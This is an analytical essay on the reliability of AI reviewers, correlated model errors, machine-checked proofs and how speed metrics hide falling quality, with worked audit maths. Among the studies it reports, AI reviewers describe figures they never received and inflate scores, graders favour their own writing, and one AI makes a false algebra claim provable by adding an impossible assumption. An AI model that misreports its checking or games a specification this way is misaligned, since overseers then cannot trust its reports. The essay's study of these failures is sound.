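*SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) tested eight leading models on 350 pull requests. When the models saw only the changed lines, they found 15% to 31% of the issues that human reviewers had raised. More background information made them worse. All eight did better with a short prompt that summarised the change than with a slightly longer one that also described how the program runs and what its tests cover.

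The two studies count different things. People probably agree more easily on a bug that someone fixed than on an issue that one reviewer raised, and a second human reviewer would not raise all the same issues either. Scoring an AI reviewer against a list of known problems also leaves out any real problems it finds that people missed.

Long discussions seem to be even harder for AI systems to check. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) tested reviews that went through several rounds of comments and revisions. Existing AI review tools found few of the defects, especially when the evidence emerged only as the discussion went on. The test included GPT-5.2, which newer models have since surpassed.

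AI reviewers have done much worse on scientific papers, at least with older models. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference. A careful reader could find each one from the paper alone. For example, an abstract might claim that a method was 2.5 times as fast when the results section gave 2.25. Two AI models, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large, caught 12.1% of the errors. They caught 22.2% when the prompt included one more sentence telling them to cross-check the numbers, tables and figures.

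With the ordinary prompt, neither model noticed when Alharbi reversed a trend so that accuracy "degrades" in the text but improves in the tables. The models caught fewer errors and gave higher scores when they also received the papers' figures. When they received only the text, half of their reviews described figures they had never seen. They scored both clearly rejected and clearly accepted papers at roughly 7 out of 10, while human reviewers' scores averaged 3.4 for the rejected papers and 6.8 for the accepted ones.

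Current models would probably catch many more of these errors, since the Pixtral version dates from November 2024. Alharbi did not test human reviewers on the planted errors, so it is unclear how far behind them the models were. The extra sentence may still help newer models. A model asked only for "a review" can produce one that looks complete after comparing very little, and a precise instruction takes little effort to write. Porter, Votta and Basili's students likewise found more faults when they had a specific procedure to follow.

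### AI reviewers in real projects

An AI reviewer that finds real errors can still waste people's time with false alarms. Suppose it checks 900 figures in 100 briefs, and 10 of the figures are wrong. It catches 8 of those but also objects to 5% of the 890 correct figures, or about 45, so only 8 of its roughly 53 objections are right. An analyst who has opened six filings and found no error may well ignore the seventh objection.

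Programmers on GitHub seem to act on AI reviewers' comments less often than on human reviewers' comments. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury and Ferdous, 2026) cites an analysis in which programmers acted on 60% of comments from human reviewers but only 0.9% to 19.2% of those from AI reviewers, depending on the AI reviewer. The paper's own study covers AI-written pull requests that had received comments but no formal decision from a reviewer. Maintainers merged 45.2% of the 281 that only AI systems had reviewed and 68.4% of the 1,176 that only people had reviewed.

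The gap in merge rates is weak evidence that AI reviews are worse. People may choose to review the changes they want and leave the unpromising ones to the AI reviewer. Chowdhury and Ferdous also searched the AI reviewers' comments for words that indicate serious problems, such as crashes or security flaws. In 60% of the rejected pull requests with only AI reviews, at most 30% of the comments contained such words. But they did not count the comments on merged pull requests, where the share may have been just as low.

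AI review does not necessarily reduce the work left for people. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) compared 689 maintainers who started using Copilot Reviewer, an AI reviewer GitHub introduced in February 2025, with 1,902 who did not. The adopters went on to review about 10% more pull requests, with about 14% more comments on each.

Part of the reason is that more work arrived. Submissions from people jumped in the first month and later fell below those in the comparison group, while submissions from automated accounts kept rising. Pull requests from people were merged slightly faster if Copilot had reviewed them, but those from automated accounts took longer. Most of these accounts were simple programs for routine updates, so the result may not apply to AI coding agents. The maintainers also chose when to adopt the tool, and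 some may have adopted it because they expected more work. Xu and colleagues measured workload and speed, but not whether fewer bugs got through.

### A reviewer with the wrong error rate

Lijo's experiment shows how much an AI reviewer's work can depend on one number in its instructions. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could choose how many of the brief's nine figures to look up. Its prompt counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each escaped error as 600 minutes. Checking all nine therefore counted as 27 minutes, which was worthwhile only if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of the drafts contained an error.

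Lijo gave the reviewer the same 40 drafts with three different prompts. Twelve of the drafts, or 30%, contained one wrong figure.

| Error rate in the prompt | Briefs that went out with a wrong figure |
|---|---|
| 30% (the truth) | 0 of 40 |
| 3% | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
| 3%, plus an instruction to treat the figure as unverified | 7 of 40 (17.5%) |

The instruction to distrust the figure made little or no difference, since a gap of two briefs could easily be chance. In 26 of those 40 reviews, the reviewer called the 3% unverified but then did not look anything up.

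All 16 escaped errors came from reviews in which the AI system never looked up a line that would have exposed the error. It corrected the figure in all 20 reviews where it did look up such a line. So the model could recognise a wrong figure, and a more capable model with the same prompt might have made the same mistakes.

The reviewer's choice was reasonable given what Lijo had told it. At a 3% error rate, skipping the check would lose an average of 18 minutes to errors, less than the 27 minutes a full check takes. But the true error rate was ten times higher. Based on the times given in the prompt, relying on the false rate saved about 21 minutes of checking per draft but lost 135 minutes to missed errors.

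A company can avoid this problem by leaving claims about the drafter's record out of the reviewer's prompt. Lijo cites research in which removing misleading background information restored AI code reviewers' ability to find flaws. The company can also require a lookup for every figure and have ordinary software count the lookups, as Lijo's software did. The count would have shown immediately which briefs nobody had checked, while the reviewer's written comments might not have.

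The experiment used one model, one kind of task and planted errors. Lijo had also hoped to test the reviewer on natural errors, but the cheaper model that wrote the drafts, Claude Haiku 5.5, made none in 140 briefs. In a separate comparison, having Haiku write a brief and Sonnet review it cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having Sonnet write it alone. Neither method left any errors in the finished briefs. An AI reviewer may therefore have nothing to find when a good model does simple work.

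### Why a second AI reviewer may add little

Suppose an AI reviewer misses 20% of defects, and a company adds a second that also misses 20%. If their misses are independent, both will miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of defects. But that share could be higher because some defects may be undetectable to both, perhaps because neither has access to the client's request.

If a tenth of all defects are invisible in this way, then out of 1,000 defects each reviewer misses those 100, plus 100 of the other 900. Each reviewer therefore has a one-in-nine chance of missing a visible defect, and both miss about 11 of them (900 × 1/9 × 1/9). Together they miss about 111 defects, or 11%. Adding more reviewers barely lowers this rate, because they would also miss the 100 invisible defects.

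| Number of reviewers | Missed by all if misses are independent | Missed by all if a tenth of defects are invisible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% |

AI graders often make the same errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, had several AI systems make 5,003 judgments that people had already made, on material such as student essays, chemistry answers and chatbot replies. One system, Jev, only picks from a list of permitted answers and gives its confidence in each. On the errors Jev made with the highest confidence, models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. For a similar system from Perplexity, the figures were 86.5% and 48%.

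More expensive models from the same three companies repeated those errors too. Passing the uncertain cases from one system to another raised accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single grader, even with ideal settings.

In this study, an "error" is a disagreement with human graders. On most of the material with graded scales, Jev and the other companies' models were stricter than those graders, so some of the overlap in their errors may come from interpreting an unclear standard the same way. Their errors might overlap less when they look for a wrong revenue figure, since that has a definite answer.

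### Does a different model help?

A model from another company is a better second reviewer than a second copy of the same model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they come from the same developer or have the same underlying design. It also found that more accurate models share more errors, so the best models from two rival companies may be less independent than they appear.

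Using a different model as the checker also avoids a system's bias towards its own work. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites research in which AI models that graded text preferred their own writing. This matters most when a model chooses between drafts, because it might pick its own over a better one. Companies should probably not let the model that wrote a brief decide whether it is better than an analyst's version.

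The same paper describes a low-effort way to find some errors without knowing the right answer. Someone asks a model whether a claim is true and, separately, whether its opposite is true. If the model answers yes to both, at least one answer must be wrong. Consistent answers are much weaker evidence, because the model can be wrong both times.

Teams that use several models also need a rule for combining their answers. In *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening*, Mäntylä, Matsubara and colleagues (2026) had AI models search 445 research papers for studies carried out in the software industry. When a paper counted only if all three models chose it, the models selected 43 papers and a researcher selected 33, with a kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.77. If a choice by either of two models had been enough, the total would have been 228 and the kappa 0.13. One model had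 treated almost any claim of relevance to industry as a study done in industry.

The stricter rule suited a search for the most notable papers. A company looking for defects might prefer to investigate every objection from any reviewer, but then one model that misinterprets a key term can overwhelm the analyst with false alarms. Mäntylä and colleagues recommend running several models and first testing whether each interprets the key terms correctly.

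After an AI review, a person may be a more useful second reviewer than another AI system. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) compared scores for scientific papers and found a correlation of 0.49 between AI reviewers, but only 0.15 between AI and human reviewers. Reviewers who judge differently are more likely to notice different problems. However, the low correlation could also mean that the AI scores, the human scores or both are poor guides to quality.

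Baumann and colleagues also found that AI reviewers can give papers higher scores for better wording alone. When they had an AI model rewrite papers without doing new research, the AI reviewers' scores rose by an average of 0.45 points. If a company uses AI both to improve the wording of its briefs and to approve them, approvals might rise even though the errors in the figures remain.

Giving AI reviewers different evidence may help more than giving them different names. One reviewer could receive the filings and check the figures, while another receives only the client's request and lists what the brief should contain. No study cited here tests this arrangement, but it addresses the most obvious reason both reviewers would miss the same problem, which is that they lack the same document.

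### Machine-checked proofs

Machine-checked proofs avoid the problem of trusting an AI reviewer's judgment. In *Prediction* (2025), the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann argues that it doesn't matter if an AI system invents nonsense while writing a proof, because the proof checker will reject it and the system can try again. People need to trust only the checker, which is a small program that experts have examined closely.

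AI has greatly reduced the effort such proofs take. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries (collections of code that other programs use). This kind of work used to take experts years. Claude also found long-unnoticed bugs.

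Fuzz tests feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes, but they can't try every possible input. A proof covers all inputs up to a stated size. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, the project automatically turned existing fuzz tests into precise statements for Claude to prove. Claude also prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed.

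EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the guarantees cover 239 particular test programs, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of one type of chip running Linux. Within those limits, the programs will not crash or misuse memory. This does not mean that the 123 libraries are free of bugs. For example, a library that converts dates could satisfy such a proof and still return the wrong date every time.

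Someone therefore has to check the specification, the statement of what the program should do. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example in which an AI system had to translate a deliberately false step of algebra into formal language: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The correct answer is 45, because 3^(x+2) is nine times 3^x. The system added the condition that *x* is a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable. A proof checker would correctly accept the proof.

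A specification can also describe the wrong program. In another example from Tolmach and Klaus, researchers asked Claude to describe how Etcd, a widely used database, keeps its copies in agreement. Claude more or less reproduced the textbook description of Etcd's method, which passed every formal check but had little to do with Etcd's actual code. An AI reviewer does not fully solve this problem either. In a study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty specifications.

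Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have a reason to stress how much expertise it takes, but their examples are convincing because a reader can check the algebra. The software engineer Alperen Keles is very optimistic about the technology but makes a similar point in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026). People mean many different things by "formally verified", and verified systems can still have bugs. A buyer should ask which property the proof covers, for which inputs and under which assumptions.

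### When AI review is enough

The strongest argument for AI review is its low price. At list prices, Lijo's 564 sessions would have cost $9.27 in total, or less than two cents each. AI reviewers can also handle volumes that people can't. According to Xu and colleagues, the organisers of a 2026 AI conference with more than 23,000 submissions produced AI reviews within a day. AI reviewers don't get tired after thirty briefs. Newer models also catch more bugs than older ones.

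Baumann and colleagues cite a survey from that conference in which participants rated AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria, including identifying technical errors. Participants also thought the AI reviews were more likely to exaggerate minor issues and to contain technical errors. The survey measured opinions, so it doesn't show how many errors either kind of review caught.

Whether an AI reviewer can work alone depends mainly on how much harm a missed defect would do. Suppose 20% of drafts contain a defect and the AI reviewer catches 80% of those, so 4% of all drafts still have an undetected defect. In the earlier example, having a person check was worthwhile when the error rate was above 10% for an internal slide or 0.85% for a client's brief. AI review would therefore be enough for the slide, but a person should still check the brief unless the AI reviewer caught nearly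 96% of the defective drafts.

The 80% has to come from an audit of the company's own work, because a reviewer that finds most bugs in published code may be poor at finding omissions in briefs. When an AI reviewer flags nothing, the person also shouldn't take that as evidence that the figures are right, or automation bias will lead them to over-trust the review instead of the draft.

AI review alone is therefore most reasonable for work that is easy to correct later, such as internal notes, first drafts and small, well-tested code changes that a team can quickly reverse. It is also a sensible first pass on almost anything else, because removing the obvious defects leaves people more time for work such as court filings. On its own, it isn't enough for a medical decision, a court filing or advice on a large investment. The Kansas court held that lawyers who sign a filing can't delegate their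 duty to check it. An AI reviewer also can't be held accountable to the client if the brief is wrong.

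## How do speed metrics hide a fall in quality?

A speed metric rises as soon as someone finishes a piece of work, but people discover the defects later, if at all. Skipping a check therefore looks like higher productivity. One of Lijo's two imaginary analysts compares each draft with the filings, takes 34 minutes per brief and could finish 12 in a seven-hour day. The other only reads the draft, takes 6 minutes per brief and could finish 70. A manager who counts briefs would rate the careless analyst nearly six times as productive, and might question the careful one's pace.

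AI makes skipping the check much more tempting. An analyst who takes 90 minutes to write the brief by hand and 28 minutes to check it would raise output by less than a third by skipping the check. When AI writes the draft, the same 28 minutes are most of the time spent on the brief, so skipping the check would more than double output.

### Who pays for the defect

Suppose an analyst sends out an unchecked brief that mistakenly gives six months' revenue for Company A. The brief counts towards that week's output. Three weeks later, the client's accountant notices the error and spends a morning tracing it, which costs the analyst's company nothing. The client complains to an account manager, who spends an afternoon on the problem and records the time under client relations. A colleague then corrects the brief, which raises output again if the company counts every document it sends.

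Lijo compares this to a story about Frank Gilbreth, an efficiency engineer who for a while shaved with two razors at once. This saved him 44 seconds, but one morning he lost two minutes bandaging his throat. Gilbreth easily decided to give up the second razor because he had both saved the seconds and lost the minutes. In a company, the person who saves time and the person who loses it are often different people with different managers.

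InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) describes a survey by Atlassian, which sells project-management software. Engineering leaders said they spent more time managing and correcting AI output than developers did, which suggests that some of this work shifts to them. The share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. Developers may have begun to subtract the time they spend on corrections, or become better at estimating.

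A fall in quality can also take months to show. In *Measuring AI's Unintended Consequences*, Shore (2026) describes tracking his engineers' time when he ran a software department. He separated work that customers value, such as new features, from work such as fixing bugs and dealing with outages. Trends took three to six months to appear, and he needed a year to be confident that an improvement had lasted. He expects serious damage from AI to show sooner, because making software harder to change takes less effort than making it easier to change. Even so, a company that counts output every week could reward a team for its speed well before anyone notices the extra bug fixes.

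### Goodhart's law and the multitask problem

In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical relationships tend to break down once a government relies on them to control the economy. The best-known wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in a 1997 article on audits of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The number of merged pull requests, for example, may be a fair guide to a team's output until the team's bonus depends on it. Programmers then have a reason to split one change into two, choose easy tasks and approve each other's work without reading it.

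Quality can suffer even if nobody cheats. In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed jobs with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If the tasks compete for the same time, a larger reward for the measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured one. Without a bonus for output, checking a brief doesn't affect the analyst's pay. If the analyst gets a bonus of $3 per brief, each 28-minute check costs about $14 in lost bonus, because the analyst could produce between four and five more unchecked briefs in that time.

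Holmström and Milgrom show that an employer may do best to pay a fixed salary with no bonus, even if it can measure one of the tasks perfectly. This holds when the unmeasured task is important enough and people will put some effort into their work without a bonus. It also means a more accurate count of briefs wouldn't help, because the company already counts them accurately but has no similar measure of checking. The result is weaker when the two tasks support each other, for instance if careful checking teaches the analyst to write better prompts and so produce briefs faster.

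### Where quality drift comes from

Quality can also fall when nobody is trying to meet a target. Quality drift is a gradual change in finished work that no single check reveals, and it has at least four sources.

| What changes | How it might affect the briefs | Effect on the number finished |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The supplier updates it, and it picks the six-month column more often | None |
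| The inputs | Clients start asking about banks, whose income statements have a different layout | Little or none |
| The reviewers' attention | They tire, or get used to clean drafts, and open fewer filings | Rises |
| The standard | They stop sending back briefs that leave out one-off gains | Rises |

Real examples include Anthropic's changes to Claude Code in spring 2026, the GitHub reviewers who became more willing to approve AI-written work (although that work may have improved), and the gradual drop in standards while Schipper judged competition entries.

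When reviewers lose attention or lower their standards, they work faster, so speed metrics improve as quality falls. A manager may mistake this for a gain in efficiency and raise the target. Weaker review can also hide a decline in the model's output. If reviewers have stopped opening the filings, nobody will notice that the model has started to pick the wrong column.

### A company that set out to double its output

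In June 2025, the chief technology officer of an unnamed medium-sized software company emailed its engineers a goal of doubling their productivity within twelve months by using AI. The company would measure progress by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses the company's internal records, which cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company gave its engineers unlimited use of AI coding tools, so the results are closer to a best case than to what a typical company should expect.

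| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

In the tenth month after the email, output per active developer reached 2.09 times its earlier level. The company's own measure, which counts only merged pull requests and includes engineers' inactive months, rose to 2.31 times its earlier level.

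The email seems to have had little direct effect. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and allowed for changes among colleagues in the same month. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started and kept rising with use, to roughly 1.5 times the earlier level. The rest of the increase reached everyone at about the same time, in early 2026. AI may have caused some of it, for example through better models, but it's impossible to tell how much from the data. Developers also chose when to start and how much to use the tools, so even the 1.5 figure is uncertain.

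The engineers do not appear to have gamed the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. New features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance. The engineers worked slightly more, with about one extra active day a month and more activity outside normal hours, but the extra days explain at most a fifth of the increase. These figures don't measure how useful the additional code was, and some of the added length may just be AI's wordier style.

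Human reviewers could not keep up with the extra code. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without a comment roughly doubled. AI reviewers took on much of the remaining reviews. Late in the period, the company also began to approve some changes automatically with an AI review.

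A second speed metric gave a misleading picture of this. In 2025, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests took longer and longer, at one point more than about 66 hours from first commit to merge. The figure fell in early 2026 because more changes were avoiding careful review, not because careful review had become faster. For pull requests on which a person had commented, the equivalent figure was still about 73 hours, compared with about 63 before the surge.

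### Did quality hold?

The available measures of quality hardly changed. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. Authors were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix within a week of merging an AI-written change than after other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so they were probably just busier. The 0.5-point gap between these two increases is well within what chance could produce.

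Quality may have held despite the drop in human review. Much of the review that disappeared may not have been catching many bugs, since reviewers also comment on names, layout and style. AI reviewers may have caught some of what people used to catch, and the company may have kept human attention for the changes that needed it most. People still seem to have been reading some of the code. AI-written pull requests received about 9% more human comments than others by the same author in the same month, after allowing for size, and took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge.

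Alternatively, the measures may have been too coarse to show a fall in quality. A defect leads to a revert only if somebody notices it, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of patching it. He and colleagues had no records of outages or customer-reported bugs, and they looked for follow-up fixes for only two weeks. Code that is hard to understand might cause no trouble until someone has to change it a year later.

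He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, each developer opened 2.6 times as many bug fixes as they would have without AI, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. The engineers may have finally had time to fix old bugs, or they may have been repairing defects in new AI-written code. The records don't distinguish the two, and every fix counted towards the target.

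A stable bug rate can also hide a rising number of bugs. If 2% of changes contain a serious bug, a company releases 20 such bugs a month when it merges 1,000 changes and 62 when it merges 3,100. Customers may be happy to accept more bugs if the extra changes bring three times as many improvements, but those who use only the old features get the bugs without the benefit.

He and colleagues interpret their findings as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right, but the findings are much weaker evidence against a slow one. The company could probably learn more from its own records of outages and customer complaints, which the researchers did not have.

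### Evidence from other software teams

An earlier study led by the same researcher did find signs of a slow decline. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool, with 1,380 similar projects that had not. Programmers on the Cursor projects added several times as much code in the first month, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from software that scans code for likely problems rose by 30%, and a measure of code complexity rose by about 41%. Both stayed high after the gain in speed had disappeared.

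Part of the rise reflects larger programs, since more code produces more warnings. When the researchers allowed for program size and other changes over time, the effect on warnings disappeared, but the code was about 9% more complex than in comparable projects. More complex code and more warnings predicted slower work later. But complexity would have to roughly triple to cancel out the gain from Cursor, so the researchers suspect that many developers also lost enthusiasm and stopped using the tool. Most of the projects adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025, and AI coding tools have improved a great deal since.

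*Echoes of AI* (2025), a controlled experiment, detected no consistent advantage or disadvantage for code written with AI when other people later extended it. Nearly all of the 151 participants were professional developers. Some first added a feature to a web application, with or without AI. Others, who did not know the program from the first stage, then extended the resulting code without AI.

The two results may both be right. The experiment tested whether AI makes one feature harder for the next person to work on, not what happens when a team spends months adding features faster than anyone can read them. The Cursor study covers that situation, but it measures complexity and warnings rather than the time people lost to them. A team might see no harm if it uses AI to write the same amount of code as before, but some harm if it writes three times as much. The experiment's paper also names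 excessive code generation as a risk that future work should examine.

Surveys of software teams suggest that the trade-off between speed and quality is common but avoidable. DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud, asks teams how often they release software and how often those releases cause trouble. Google (2025) reports that AI use is associated with more frequent releases and less stable software. Nearly 40% of respondents belonged to groups that did well on both speed and stability, so Google calls the trade-off "a myth". That goes a little too far, because the survey shows that some teams are both fast and stable, but not that a team can double its output without losing stability. The best teams may have had good tests long before they started using AI.

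DORA's latest report, on the financial return from AI, predicts that most organisations will go through a temporary dip in productivity before they see a return. Google (2026) attributes the dip partly to a "verification tax", the work of checking what AI produces. According to InfoQ (2026), the report also warns of an "instability tax" and calls its calculations a "high-uncertainty estimate" meant to start a conversation. Google sells AI coding tools, so it has a reason to present the dip as temporary.

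Some companies have reacted to the larger volume before any clear fall in quality. After its monthly merged changes more than doubled, Spotify reviewed its quality and reliability controls and changed how it tests software, monitors it and reverses faulty releases, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). This is Spotify's own account, but its decision makes sense even if the average change is as good as before, because more changes mean more chances for something to break.

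### Judging staff by their AI use

Some employers set targets for the use of AI itself. Shopify told its staff that using AI effectively was "a fundamental expectation", and Coinbase dismissed engineers who had not adopted the tools, according to the press reports that He and colleagues cite. It is a short step from such rules to ranking employees by how often they use AI or how many tokens they consume. (Tokens are the small pieces of text by which suppliers measure and price AI use.)

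AI use is an even weaker proxy than merged pull requests, because it measures input rather than output. At the company with the doubling target, average monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, about twentyfold. Pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times over the same months. A manager who looked only at spending would have greatly overestimated the progress. An analyst could climb a ranking based on AI use by having AI rewrite every brief five times, without improving the revenue figures.

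The quarter of developers who used AI most increased their output about threefold, while light users gained nothing. But the most productive people may also have found the most uses for AI, so making light users use more AI might not produce the same gains. Shore would treat a sharp change in one person's token use as a reason to ask what has happened, not as a measure of performance. That seems sensible, since a sudden jump could mean that the person has found a good new method or that the code has become so tangled that the AI system needs many attempts.

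### When people misjudge their own speed

Companies that don't count output often ask staff how much time AI saves them, but the answers can be badly wrong. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, describes an experiment from early 2025 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR recruited 16 experienced programmers to do 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, and decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, although the true increase could plausibly have been anywhere from 2% to 39%.

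The 19% figure is a poor guide to today's tools, which are far more capable. But experienced people, working on programs they knew well, were wrong even about whether AI had made them faster, and that is still relevant. Waiting for an AI system may feel shorter than spending the same time typing, or people may remember the occasions when it solved a hard problem at once.

METR started a larger experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In its February update, METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who returned from the original experiment, and 4% less for the new recruits. Both estimates are uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect.

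| Developers | Change in time with AI | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten of the same people, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New recruits, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR considers the new data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had withheld tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. The experiment therefore lost many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most, so METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger. METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have made people less willing to do tedious work. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity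 research*, warns against posts that present the result as proof of an 18% gain.

Some participants also told METR that their finished work differed in quality depending on whether they had used AI. Some wrote more tests or documentation in one case than in the other. So even if the times are measured perfectly, they may be for work of different quality.

People's own estimates remain much higher than these measurements. In a May 2026 survey, METR (2026) found that respondents typically thought AI made them three times as fast but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. METR's own employees reported the smallest increase in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier experiment. AI may now help respondents a great deal, but a manager would be unwise to base a budget on the threefold speed estimate.

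Even with accurate times, the result depends on the method of averaging. Suppose AI lengthens a 10-minute task to 15 minutes and shortens a 100-minute task to 80. The first task takes 50% longer and the second takes 20% less time, so the average change is a 15% increase. But total time falls from 110 minutes to 95, a saving of about 14%. Managers usually care about total hours, so they should compare the totals.

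Lijo reanalysed METR's original data and found a slowdown of 19% or 24%, depending on the type of average. AI could have helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks, because nobody did the same task both with and without it.

### Reporting time saved beside escaped defects

Lijo proposes reporting the average time AI saves per task alongside the extra defects that escape, measured as the share of finished work with a defect when people use AI minus the share when they don't. The blind audit used to measure this difference has to include work done without AI, because people also make mistakes on their own, and AI may prevent some of them.

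If AI saves time and no more defects escape, the choice is easy. If it saves time but lets more defects through, the company has to decide how many minutes a defect is worth. Lijo does not choose a value, because it depends on the stakes, and instead calculates the cost at which the decision changes:

break-even defect cost = time saved per task / extra escaped defects per task

Suppose AI saves 18 minutes per task, but three more defects per hundred tasks get past review. That is 18/0.03, or 600 minutes, saved for each extra defect, so AI saves time overall only if a missed defect takes less than ten hours to deal with.

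| Cost of an escaped defect | Later cost of the extra defects, per task | Overall result per task |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 1.8 minutes | 16.2 minutes saved |
| 600 minutes | 18 minutes | No difference |
| 3,000 minutes | 90 minutes | 72 minutes lost |

A speed metric would show the same 18 minutes in every row. With the break-even cost, a team that makes internal slides and a team that writes loan applications can reach different decisions from the same report, and both can be right. The formula also applies when AI makes work slower but with fewer defects. In that case, AI is worthwhile only when a defect costs more than the break-even amount.

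The calculation uses only measured times and audited defects, so it does not depend on the model of how long a reviewer should check. But it needs many audits. Suppose a company audits 400 pieces of work of each kind and finds defects in 5% of those made with AI and 2% of the others. The measured difference is three percentage points, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 5.5, which would put the break-even cost between about 325 and 3,900 minutes. With only 100 of each, the company could not be sure that more defects get through when AI is used. It should report the range along with the estimate, or a manager may treat 600 minutes as exact.

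The number of escaped defects can become a target too. If a team's bonus depends on it, the team has a reason to argue that a defect is only a matter of taste, or to offer the auditor its best work, so the auditor should be independent and choose the sample at random. He and colleagues could estimate how much faster the software company's engineers worked, but not its break-even cost, because they had no audit of the changes the engineers merged before and after the target was set.

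## How can a manager detect quality drift and keep review from lapsing?

A manager can detect quality drift by auditing a random sample of finished work every week and plotting the share of items with a defect. A single audit gives a rough idea of that week's quality, and repeated audits show whether quality is getting worse, which a count of finished items can't do.

### The weekly audit

The sample has to come from all the team's finished work, including items nobody reviewed, and software should pick the items. Someone then removes the names and any sign of whether AI produced the work before an auditor grades each item against its sources. Afterwards, the manager can restore those details and compare AI-written work with the rest, or briefs on banks with briefs on retailers.

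Suppose a company audits 200 items a week and has found defects in 4% of them over the past six months. That averages 8 defective items a week, but chance alone makes the count vary between 3 and 13 in about 95% of weeks. A manager who demands an explanation whenever the count rises from 5 to 12 will waste a lot of people's time.

Walter Shewhart of Bell Labs invented the control chart in the 1920s to separate such ordinary variation from real changes. The chart has a line at the usual rate and a limit that chance alone seldom crosses. The limit is normally three standard deviations from the baseline, as in University of Minnesota Morris' *P Chart*. For a baseline rate *p* and *n* items a week:

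upper limit = *p* + 3 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = 0.04 + 3 × √(0.04 × 0.96 / 200) = 0.082

The limit is therefore 8.2%, so 17 defective items in a week trigger an alarm. If the true defect rate hasn't changed, this happens only about once in six years, so an alarm is worth investigating. But the chart is slow to reveal a moderate decline in quality. If the true rate rises to 6%, clients receive 50% more defects, yet the count reaches 17 in only about one week in eleven. The chart has roughly a one-in-seven chance of showing no alarm for 20 weeks.

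Small teams can't rely on a chart like this. If a team writes 20 briefs a month and audits every one, the alarm goes off at 4 defective briefs in a month. If the defect rate rose from 4% to 6%, that would happen only about once in 34 months. The team will learn more by finding out how each defect got through.

### Catching a small rise sooner

Larger samples bring the limit closer to the baseline.

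| Items audited per week | Upper limit | Chance of an alarm each week at a 6% rate | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8.2% | 9% | 11 weeks |
| 400 | 6.9% | 23% | 4 weeks |
| 800 | 6.1% | 46% | 2 weeks |

They also take a lot of time to grade. At ten minutes per item, 200 items take 33 hours a week and 800 take 133, even when nothing is wrong.

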